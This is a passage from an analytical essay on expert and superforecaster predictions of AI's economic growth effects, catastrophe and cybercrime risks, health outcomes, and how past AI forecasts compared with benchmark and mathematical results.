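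If everyone agreed that rapid AI would add 20 percentage points of growth, the variance between scenarios would be 400 times as large, about 48, and would make up over 95% of the total. Differences in growth forecasts would then come almost entirely from disagreement about how good AI will get. In fact, the economists' disagreement about AI hardly affects their growth forecasts, because most of them think AI won't change growth by much, however good it gets.

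So the result weakens Cunningham's argument less than it first seems to, because it describes a group that mostly shares a modest view of AI's effects. Both kinds of disagreement could matter a great deal between one of these economists and someone who expects AI to do all human work and growth to reach 30%.

Karger and colleagues note that two people can read the same scenario and imagine different things. If Tom pictures an AI system that just meets the description of rapid progress and Maria pictures one far beyond it, the method counts the resulting gap in their growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect is small because participants' written explanations describe broadly similar AI.

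Another problem is that the method combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it can't count disagreement about the probability of the slow scenario as disagreement about AI. The economists disagreed most about that probability, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 17% to 60%. But the two scenarios' growth forecasts are only 0.6 points apart. By my rough estimate, separating the scenarios would move between one and two percentage points of the variance into the disagreement about AI, leaving far more in the disagreement about effects.

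### Why economists expect modest growth

Economists most often cited delay as the explanation. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably, because firms had to reorganise before they could use them well. Several economists expected the statistics to exaggerate the delay. A firm that adopts AI spends money on retraining staff and redesigning its work. National accounts don't count the result as an asset, so the firm's costs rise at once but its measured output rises only later.

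Many also expected AI to run into things it can't speed up. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, mentions power stations, chips, data centres and robot factories, which all take years to build, and industries where human labour is the bottleneck.

Such industries can hold back the whole economy, through what economists call Baumol's cost disease. Suppose AI makes productivity grow by 20% a year in a fifth of the economy, while it grows by 1% everywhere else. Overall growth is at first

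0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8%.

But as the goods that AI produces get cheaper, people spend a larger share of their money on things like childcare and haircuts. Once the part of the economy growing at 20% is only 5% of spending, and the rest grows at 1%, overall growth falls to about 2% (0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 1), even though AI is improving as quickly as before.

Other economists said that an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and climate change could cancel out some of AI's benefit. Some thought rapid AI progress could itself reduce growth by causing mass departures from the workforce, social unrest or an AI catastrophe.

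Published estimates of the effects of current and near-term AI are mostly modest too. Karger and colleagues cite Acemoglu (2024), who expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, because most of the tasks it can do are not worth much or not yet reliably automated. Aghion and Bunel (2024) put the gain at 0.5 to 1.3 points. The economists in the study are between the two for 2030, with a median forecast of 1.2%, about a quarter of a point above the recent rate.

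Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to add little to growth by 2030, but a weaker one for 2050. If AI could do nearly all human work by the end of 2030, firms would have had about 15 years to adapt before the second growth period begins. Yet the economists' growth forecast under rapid progress rises only from 3.3% in the first period to 3.5% in the second. The AI experts' forecast rises from 3.7% to 5.3%, which is much closer to what someone would predict if slow adoption were the main obstacle. Many economists must either also expect lasting bottlenecks or have stayed close to the historical numbers. Karger and colleagues consider the latter possible, since the survey displayed a graph of past growth next to the question.

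### The case for much faster growth

The argument for explosive growth starts from the idea that human labour normally limits an economy. Suppose every dollar of machinery produces 50 cents of output a year and people invest 40% of output in more machinery. The stock of machinery then grows by 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% a year, before wear and tear. That can't last in today's economy, because machines need people to operate them, and each extra machine adds less output when there is nobody to run it.

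If AI and robots could also do the work, doubling the machines would double output, and growth could continue at a constant rate. If AI also did the research, each dollar of machinery would produce more every year, and the growth rate would rise. Karger and colleagues cite a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023) of models in which this feedback makes growth faster than exponential. They also cite Erdil and Besiroglu (2024), who give roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if developers build AI that can broadly replace human labour. Others have discussed growth of around 30% a year, which would make the economy about 700 times as large after 25 years.

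No group's median came close to this, even assuming the rapid scenario. Some economists doubted that a developed country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has. That is reasonable evidence, but someone who expects explosive growth can answer that no earlier technology could replace human labour in general. History is a good guide only if AI, like electricity, turns out to be unable to do so, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

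The argument that adoption takes time has a similar weakness. Firms were slow to use electricity because people had to work out how to redesign factories. In the rapid scenario, AI can manage a company as well as a highly competent chief executive, so it could presumably do much of the redesigning. Economists can reply that the scenario only describes what AI is able to do. Regulators might forbid its use, customers might dislike it, and power stations would still take time to build, however good the manager.

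Baumol's cost disease seems to me the strongest reply to the case for explosive growth, because even a few essential tasks that only people can do would eventually limit growth in the whole economy. The argument weakens as AI replaces more labour, and in the rapid scenario AI replaces much of it, with robots that can work in any home in the world faster and more reliably than most people. But the scenario doesn't specify that AI can do every job, so economists could accept the whole description and still expect important bottlenecks.

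Participants with the highest growth forecasts mostly expected scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh all the factors slowing growth. Some of them doubted that US GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world. They wondered whether it would include economic activity in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

### Higher forecasts from LEAP

LEAP's experts expected more growth under rapid progress than the experts in the main study did. These are the median forecasts of US growth in 2050 under rapid progress:

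| | Main study | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 5.5% |
| All experts | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Economists, AI experts and the public all gave higher answers in LEAP. The gap between the two medians for all experts also reflects the different mix of experts. Economists, who expect less growth than the other experts, are 57% of the experts in the main study but 23% of those in LEAP's comparison sample. The superforecasters' median is above the economists' in the main study but below it in LEAP, which is another reason to give little weight to their order.

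In Wave 10, a few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about advanced economies as a whole, which have grown by about 2% a year for two decades. The median expert expected 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and gave a one-in-ten chance of at least 10%. LEAP's experts had also given 5% for the United States in February, so the new forecast isn't a sign that they had become more optimistic about the typical outcome. The high end was a little higher than in February, when they gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 8.6%.

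The experts expected growth to change less in developing economies. These economies grew by 4.4% in 2025 and by nearly 6% a year in the 2000s. The median forecast for 2050 under rapid progress was close to 6%, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 11%. Poor countries have often grown by moving workers from low-productivity jobs into more productive ones, such as factory work. Some participants thought AI and robots would prevent this, and that manufacturing might return to rich countries once cheap labour no longer mattered.

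## Forecasts of harms and benefits if AI reaches a given level

FRI has used its slow and rapid scenarios to ask about much more than growth. In 2026 it asked LEAP's panel how many people would die of malaria, how much online crime would cost and how likely AI was to cause a global catastrophe, each time assuming that AI had reached a certain level by 2030. The difference between the slow and rapid answers can be a very poor estimate of the effect of faster AI progress, even if every forecaster answers carefully.

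### News about the world, or a cause

Just as a mask mandate can be a sign of a bad epidemic, rapid AI progress can be news about other things that affect the risk of catastrophe, as well as a cause of it. Suppose Maria thinks that progress by 2030 will be either slow or rapid, and that the leading countries are equally likely to race each other or to cooperate. A race brings in money, so she gives rapid progress an 80% chance if there is one and 20% if there isn't. She also thinks a race makes disaster more likely at any speed, because companies skimp on testing. These are her probabilities of an AI catastrophe by 2100:

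| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Race | 8% | 11.5% |
| Cooperation | 0.5% | 4% |

In both rows, rapid progress adds 3.5 percentage points. But if Maria learns only that progress was rapid, she'll also conclude that there was probably a race (an 80% chance). Her forecast is then

0.8 × 11.5 + 0.2 × 4 = 10%.

If she learns that progress was slow, a race is only 20% likely, and her forecast is

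0.2 × 8 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 2%.

Of the eight-point gap, 3.5 points come from the speed itself, and the other 4.5 come from what she infers about the race from that speed.

An official who learns in 2031 that AI progress has been rapid should prepare for a 10% risk. If officials are considering slowing AI down but can't end the race, they should expect to reduce the risk by 3.5 percentage points, not eight.

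Maria could separate the two because she filled in the whole table, but the number of cells doubles with every yes-or-no factor she adds, so ten factors would need 1,024 forecasts. Astral Codex Ten says it would be crazy to ask people for that many, though an AI forecaster could do it cheaply. At least one company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

### When the condition never comes true

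If AI progress turns out to be slow, nobody can score the forecasts about a rapid world. Prediction markets deal with this by refunding the bets. A tournament can do the same, and honesty is still the best policy for participants, but they have less reason to work hard. If a forecaster believes *p* and reports *r*, and the condition has probability *c*, the error adds only

2*c*(*r* − *p*)²

to her expected Brier score. The economists in FRI's growth study gave rapid progress a 14% chance on average, so a careless answer about the rapid scenario would cost one of them about a seventh as much as the same mistake on an ordinary question.

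If AI progress is rapid, forecasts conditional on rapid progress can be scored but those conditional on slow progress can't, so nobody can observe the difference between the two outcomes. To get around this, FRI is experimenting with Freeciv, a strategy game in which a researcher can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Researchers can then compare conditional forecasts directly with causal ones, although forecasting a game may not be much like forecasting the world.

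### A milestone that AI reached years early

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025), an FRI study, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters for the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert forecast was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which is about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. AI reached that level much sooner than most participants expected.

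According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), superforecasters gave similar answers. The condition concerned AI's performance on a test in the first quarter of 2026, but most participants didn't expect AI to reach the specified level until after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025.

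The experts' two medians also suggest that they thought AI was unlikely to reach the milestone in time. Someone who gave both numbers could put the chance at no more than 20% (0.3/1.5). Her 1.5% was therefore a forecast for a world in which AI had reached the milestone years earlier than she expected, and she may well have pictured a system with many abilities that o3 lacked.

A later FRI survey is consistent with this. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts that FRI collected from 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts after o3 had passed the milestone. Their median forecast for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined slightly more broadly, was again 0.3%, not 1.5%. Most of the difference could be due to who took part. But we'd also expect it if forecasters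 had taken the test score as a sign of a general leap in AI ability, and AI reached the score without that leap.

The survey was about a randomised trial, the standard way to test whether one thing causes another or is only a sign of it. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks, some with only the internet and some with language models as well. Because access to the models was assigned at random, it indicated nothing else about a participant. About 5% of the novices with language models completed all three core tasks, compared with 7% of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

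Parry and colleagues could then see how forecasters reacted to a real result. The median forecast had been that 27% of the novices with language models would succeed (16% among superforecasters), so the result should have reassured them. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They expected to react more strongly if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found that a quarter of the novices with language models succeeded, and still only 5% of the others. The median forecast would then be 0.7%. This may be because such a large jump in one year would also be evidence of how fast AI was improving.

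Forecasts come closer to describing causes when the condition is something people could decide to do. Williams and colleagues asked participants to assume that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% in that case, and at 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

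The research group MIT FutureTech asked 272 experts a similar question about 24 kinds of risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) summarises their answers. The experts thought that if things continued as they were, 18 of the risks were more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. With reasonable, cost-effective precautions, the number fell to five. A world that adopts such precautions is probably well governed in other ways too, and respondents may have factored that into their lower estimates.

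### Catastrophe and crime

LEAP's Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, used conditions of a less specific kind. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about a global catastrophe, defined as the death within five years of more than 10% of the people alive at the start. It also asked about the losses from cybercrime that people report to the FBI. These are the median expert's forecasts:

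| | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related catastrophe by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |
| AI's share of all catastrophic risk | About 30% | 67% |
| Cybercrime losses, 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion |

FRI calculated AI's share of the risk for each respondent and took the median. With rapid progress, the median forecast for a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 was 15%, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, AI's 2% risk makes up 30% of the total, which implies a total of about 6.7% and leaves about 4.7% for other causes. Judging by these medians, the experts don't seem to expect rapid AI progress to make other catastrophes much more or less likely.

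Respondents disagreed about AI's share partly because they differed on what to count as AI-related. Some thought AI was becoming so involved in everything that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others still saw large risks that had little to do with AI. The first group might count an engineered pandemic as AI-related if the attackers had used a chatbot, and the second might not.

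The median expert expected reported cybercrime losses to grow more slowly through 2031 than they had recently, even if AI progress is rapid. Losses grew from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025, or about 27% a year. The median forecasts for 2031 imply growth of 14% a year with slow progress and 22% with rapid progress. The experts were unsure, though, and gave a one-in-four chance that losses would be at least $93 billion in 2031 if progress is rapid.

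FRI's summary includes superforecasters' figures for only some questions, and on those they were at least as worried as the experts. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert said 62% and the public 35%. Superforecasters and experts both thought that such an event, if it happens, is equally likely to come before or after 2035.

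This is much higher than superforecasters' very low forecasts of extinction in the XPT, but a forecaster could easily hold both views. Fifty deaths is far short of extinction, and the most common expectation was that AI would introduce errors into critical infrastructure or help with cyberattacks. Less capable AI could introduce such errors as easily as highly capable AI, and perhaps more easily.

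FRI also asked how many of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are today. Without any assumption about AI progress, the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected about the same number as today. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would become authoritarian.

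### What the gap between scenarios includes

The experts' forecasts of catastrophe by 2100 are 2% and 10%, the same as Maria's. Her table shows that less than half of such a gap could be due to speed, but not how much of the experts' gap is. FRI says only that the scenarios let it "partially identify" the added risk.

The cybercrime forecasts for 2026 are the clearest sign that respondents treated the scenarios as evidence about current AI. The median forecast for that year was 24% higher in the rapid scenario, although 2026 was nearly half over when people answered. The scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030, which can't cause crime four years earlier. Some of the difference could be a real effect of speed, because rapid progress by 2030 would probably need AI to improve quickly in the second half of 2026, but it seems more likely that respondents took rapid progress as a sign that current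 AI was already more useful to criminals than they had thought.

FRI reports that losses in 2031 would be about 52% higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. Part of that gap exists because the two forecasts start from different figures for 2026. If both had started from the same figure and grown at their own rates, the gap in 2031 would be only 23%.

For catastrophe, the main difficulty is the 70 years between the condition and the end of the forecast. A world with slow progress in 2030 may still get AGI later. In Wave 8 the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance before 2100, and in the growth study AI experts gave slow progress by 2030 an average probability of 38%. Suppose one forecaster held both views. Even if she were certain of AGI in every world without slow progress, the chance of AGI in the slow one would have to be at least

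(0.80 − 0.62) / 0.38 ≈ 47%.

If AGI were equally dangerous whenever it came, and caused all of the 10% risk in the rapid world, the risk in the slow world would be at least 4.7%. The median expert said 2%. A forecaster with all these medians must therefore think either that AGI is safer if it comes later, or that it would leave less time before 2100 for things to go wrong, or that slow progress is a sign of something else reassuring, such as more cautious governments. (No single expert need have held this combination of views, since the numbers come from three surveys.)

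In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving governments and society less time to adapt. So forecasters regarded some of the gap as an effect of speed, though their numerical forecasts can't show how much.

Their forecasts also account for how they expect people to respond to the danger. Some thought that smaller disasters would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The 10% is therefore not an estimate of the risk from rapid AI if nobody responds. Two forecasters could both give 10% but disagree widely about how dangerous the technology is, if one expects strong regulation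 and the other expects none.

Respondents may also imagine different AI when they read the same description. That matters more for catastrophe than for growth, because a few extreme cases can supply most of the risk. Suppose Priya thinks there is a 90% chance that rapid AI will roughly match its description, with a 3% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance that it will go far beyond it, with a 70% risk. Her forecast is

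0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 70 ≈ 10%,

and nearly three-quarters of it comes from AI that FRI's description doesn't require.

Even the slow scenario includes household robots that load dishwashers. The gap between scenarios therefore shows only how forecasts change from a lot of progress to an enormous amount, and excludes any effects AI has in both.

### Longer lives, but not happier ones

The same caution applies to the benefits. In Wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about health and well-being under the same scenarios. These are the median expert's forecasts:

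| | In 2023 | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

Superforecasters and the public also expected fewer deaths from the three diseases with rapid progress, but the gap between their two forecasts was smaller.

Many participants doubted that new treatments discovered by AI would save many of these lives in the near term, because they thought people die of these diseases mainly because of poverty and inadequate health systems. Several replied that AI could reduce poverty. On that view, the gap depends on the whole economy, which makes it harder to say how much of the gap AI would cause. For example, peace and open trade would help AI companies get chips and also help poor countries pay for clinics. A forecaster who hears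 that AI progress has been rapid might therefore expect fewer deaths partly because the world has probably avoided a major war.

The median expert expected US life expectancy to rise by 16 years between 2023 and 2100 with rapid AI progress and by six years with slow progress. It rose by about 13 years over the previous period of the same length, from 1946 to 2023. Under the rapid forecast, AI that can match the best humans at almost everything would raise life expectancy only slightly faster than twentieth-century medicine and public health did. Much of the ten-year gap between the two forecasts comes from the slow scenario, in which the gain is less than half the historical one. Many participants also thought that the rich would get more of the extra years.

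FRI asked experts and superforecasters how much the average American chatbot user would want for giving up access for a month. The median answer in both groups was about $450 for 2026, rising to $1,500 for 2030 if progress is rapid. Participants noted that a few heavy users who would demand huge sums raise this average, so the typical user would probably accept much less.

Yet participants expected hardly any change in how satisfied people are with their lives. The world average on a scale from 0 to 10 was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups' median forecasts for 2040 were about 5.5 to 5.6, however fast AI advanced. No group's median was above 6.1 in any scenario. They often pointed out that the 2008 financial crisis, the pandemic and recent inflation had barely moved the average. That is a good reason to expect stability, but none of those events made the world much richer or threatened to leave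 most people without work.

Forecasts of satisfaction could be similar across scenarios even if people expected AI to affect it, because opposing effects could cancel out. For example, better health could raise satisfaction while the loss of work lowered it. Some forecasters expected AI to cause a "crisis in human purpose", and others thought that most people would see little of the new wealth.

Any rough comparison of the harms and benefits depends on how much of each forecast difference is caused by rapid AI progress. A catastrophe just large enough to count would kill about 800 million of today's eight billion people, so an extra eight percentage points of risk means 64 million expected deaths. If rapid progress saved 1.1 million people a year from the three diseases between 2050 and 2100, it would save 55 million lives, slightly fewer than the expected deaths. But if speed causes only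 3.5 of the eight points, as in Maria's table, the expected deaths fall to 28 million and the benefits are larger. The harms could again be larger if part of the gap in disease deaths also reflects what rapid progress would indicate about the world, and not an effect of AI.

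## How the forecasts compare with what happened

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
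| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the four outcomes had been independent, like rolls of a die, together they would favour the experts by

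2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65 to 1.

But the four results weren't independent, because they all came from language models getting better at reasoning faster than most people expected. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts by about three to one, a real but not overwhelming advantage. The experts were surprised too, especially by the Olympiad result.

### Why the groups still tied

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were almost equally accurate. The most accurate group in the tournament outperformed the least accurate by only 0.18 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

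One reason is that most of the questions had nothing to do with AI. Many were about unlikely events, such as the use of a nuclear weapon, that didn't happen, so anyone who gave a low probability scored well. Another is that both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50.

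Expecting slow change made the superforecasters less accurate on AI and more accurate on climate, but it was a good strategy over the whole tournament. Individual forecasters failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, or another that extended the current trend. The questions were still hard, since educated members of the public did far worse than the superforecasters or the experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

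Accuracy on these questions also wasn't correlated with forecasters' views of the risks up to 2100. But there were so few questions about AI that FRI could easily have missed a link between accuracy about AI in 2025 and views of AI in 2100.

### Coding problems and time horizons

The XPT participants made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, which partly excuses how low they were. LEAP's panel had three more years of evidence, but its experts' forecasts have also been too low on the benchmarks with results so far.

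In Wave 4 of LEAP, at the end of 2025, experts forecast the best score any AI system would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. Their median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

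A reader replied that this involved very few problems. The set had only 15, and GPT-5.2 solved five. When LEAP asked the question, the four best models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 therefore raised the number solved by at least one AI system from three to five.

Luck could explain some of the jump. A model that solves a fifth of such problems on average will solve five or more out of 15 about one time in six. But the question was about the best score by any model, which lucky results can raise and unlucky ones can't lower, so forecasters should have allowed for luck. Even if GPT-5.2 was somewhat lucky, it took only a few weeks to reach a score that the median expert had expected to take five years. Some of the panel expected faster progress, including the quarter of superforecasters who forecast at least 60% by 2030.

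AI had nearly reached Wave 8's time-horizon forecast before the survey closed, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted when it published the results. The median expert expected the time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. The Mythos preview's time horizon on 8 May was 3 hours and 6 minutes, which was already 84% of the forecast increase. At the panel's implied pace of one doubling every seven months, the rest would take about four weeks.

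This probably makes the forecast look worse than it was. METR's record rises in steps, when it tests a new model, and the panel answered just before a large step. A forecaster who had the long-run trend exactly right could still have looked much too cautious in May. But the panel's forecast could be right only if there was almost no progress over the next seven months, which would be strange to expect.

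### A Millennium Prize problem

LEAP participants who doubted that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 often cited the record of one solution in 25 years. That was never a strong reason for a very low forecast. At a rate of one every 25 years, the chance of at least one more solution in the 15 years to 2040 is

1 − *e*^(−15/25) ≈ 45%,

though a forecaster would then have to reduce this for the chance that AI had no important part in it. The record is a much better reason to be surprised by the autumn of 2026. At the same rate, the chance of two solutions within 15 months is about one in 800, and by late November mathematicians had AI-assisted proofs of two of the problems in front of them.

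The first concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof by an internal AI system that a smoothly moving fluid can develop a singularity, a point at which its speed grows without limit in a finite time. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 AI agents worked together on the proof for 88 hours. Another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

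Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) treated the problem as solved, but noted that the result was controversial. IBTimes Australia was more cautious, because nobody independent had verified the proof and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, hadn't accepted it. Credit was also disputed. OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had solved a related problem.

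In OpenAI's construction, the fluid starts at rest and a smooth outside force sets it moving, as The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?* explains. This may seem to make the problem easier, but OpenAI says the official problem description allows it. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster released a stronger result, in which the fluid reaches infinite speed without an outside force. But their proof depends on a numerical certificate that they hadn't yet released when Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* appeared, and Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside the team had checked the proof.

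The second problem, the Riemann hypothesis, is a stronger case for answering LEAP's question "yes". It is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. Also on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. A computer check shows only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, so somebody also has to confirm that this statement is the Riemann hypothesis. An early Hindustan Times report said that no outsider had done so. However, IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a joint announcement on 21 November in which two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified both the proof and its statement of the hypothesis. The Clay institute, whose president said that it wrote the prize rules "in a pre-AI era", hasn't decided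 whether to award the prize.

A "yes" requires AI to at least "substantially assist". Some LEAP participants had taken this to mean any meaningful help, and others only indispensable help. Alpöge chose the approach, but he wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me", and he doesn't yet fully understand parts of the argument. That would satisfy most people. Someone who requires indispensable help could point to Alessandro Maria Masullo's 900-page draft proof, written without AI, because if it is correct, AI wasn't strictly necessary. Mathematicians are still working through that draft, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Even if it is correct, it would be hard to argue that AI didn't substantially assist with the proof that the Lean specialists certified.

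### AI forecasters against superforecasters

In LEAP's Wave 5, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench in 2028, and the median expert expected this in 2030. When FRI published those forecasts in February 2026, superforecasters still had a big lead over AI on the benchmark's "market questions", which come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. Good Judgment calculated that superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate on these questions than the nearest AI system.

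The superforecasters' lead disappeared within five months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on market questions. AI had already caught up in May on the other half of the benchmark, "dataset questions" that the institute generates automatically from sources such as share prices and economic statistics.

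"Statistically indistinguishable" is a weaker claim than "equal". If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a gap as large as the one FRI measured would appear by chance 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure is about 15%, so they may well be slightly less accurate than the superforecasters. FRI says the results fit parity better than an AI victory. LEAP asked when AI would *beat* the superforecasters, which hasn't clearly happened. But AI reached parity about a year and a half before the start of 2028, so the superforecasters' date now looks late and the experts' date even later.

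Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this contest was unfair. It again objects that the human score dates from 2024, and adds that the superforecasters worked mostly alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of their usual method. It also suggests that AI systems may copy existing forecasts. In an earlier FRI test, GPT-4.5 was given prediction-market prices, and its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. A system that copies good forecasts will score well but won't be much use on questions that have no market.

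Metaculus runs a contest that avoids several of these problems. It pits AI systems ("bots") against ten of its best human forecasters, called Pros, who answer the same new questions each season. The Pros can see and discuss each other's forecasts, and Metaculus hides them from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores of a team of the ten best bots against the Pros. For a yes-or-no question that resolves yes, the score is

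100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability),

so a negative number means that the Pros did better. The last column translates each average score into the probability the bots would have given to the right answer if the Pros had given it 70%.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent of the Pros' 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
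| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025 and had almost caught up a year later. If the two teams were equally good, a gap at least as large as the latest one would arise by chance 93.5% of the time. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment cited the Pros' victories "by a large margin" as evidence for its side, but the 2026 results no longer support that. When Metaculus (2026) launched the current version of the contest in February, it projected that AI would pass the Pros by mid-2027. That projection now looks reasonable, perhaps a little cautious.

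Four of the ten Pros individually outscored every bot in the summer. Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

The results have changed some forecasters' minds. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, withdraws his claim from a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks people often rely on judgment because they don't have time to do the research, and that AI does have time. Preseen's system came third in a Metaculus tournament in the spring. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* took that as a sign that AI and human forecasters were tied, but acknowledged that luck matters a lot in a contest of about fifty questions.

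All of this evidence comes from short-run questions, most of which resolve within months, so it is almost no help in judging whether an AI system would forecast economic growth in 2050 better than a person.

### A survey in which some forecasts were too high

Underestimating AI isn't inevitable. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what AI would do by the end of 2025. They were much more enthusiastic than LEAP's experts. AI Digest had recruited them mainly through social media and its newsletter, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task, and more cheaply, by 2030. These were their median forecasts:

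| Measure | When the survey began | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer-security tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
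| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasts were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, too low on Cybench and OSWorld, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. The forecasters also judged their own uncertainty reasonably well. About 130 people per benchmark gave a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. The result fell within 87% of the ranges for RE-Bench and 70% for Cybench, but only 58% for revenue.

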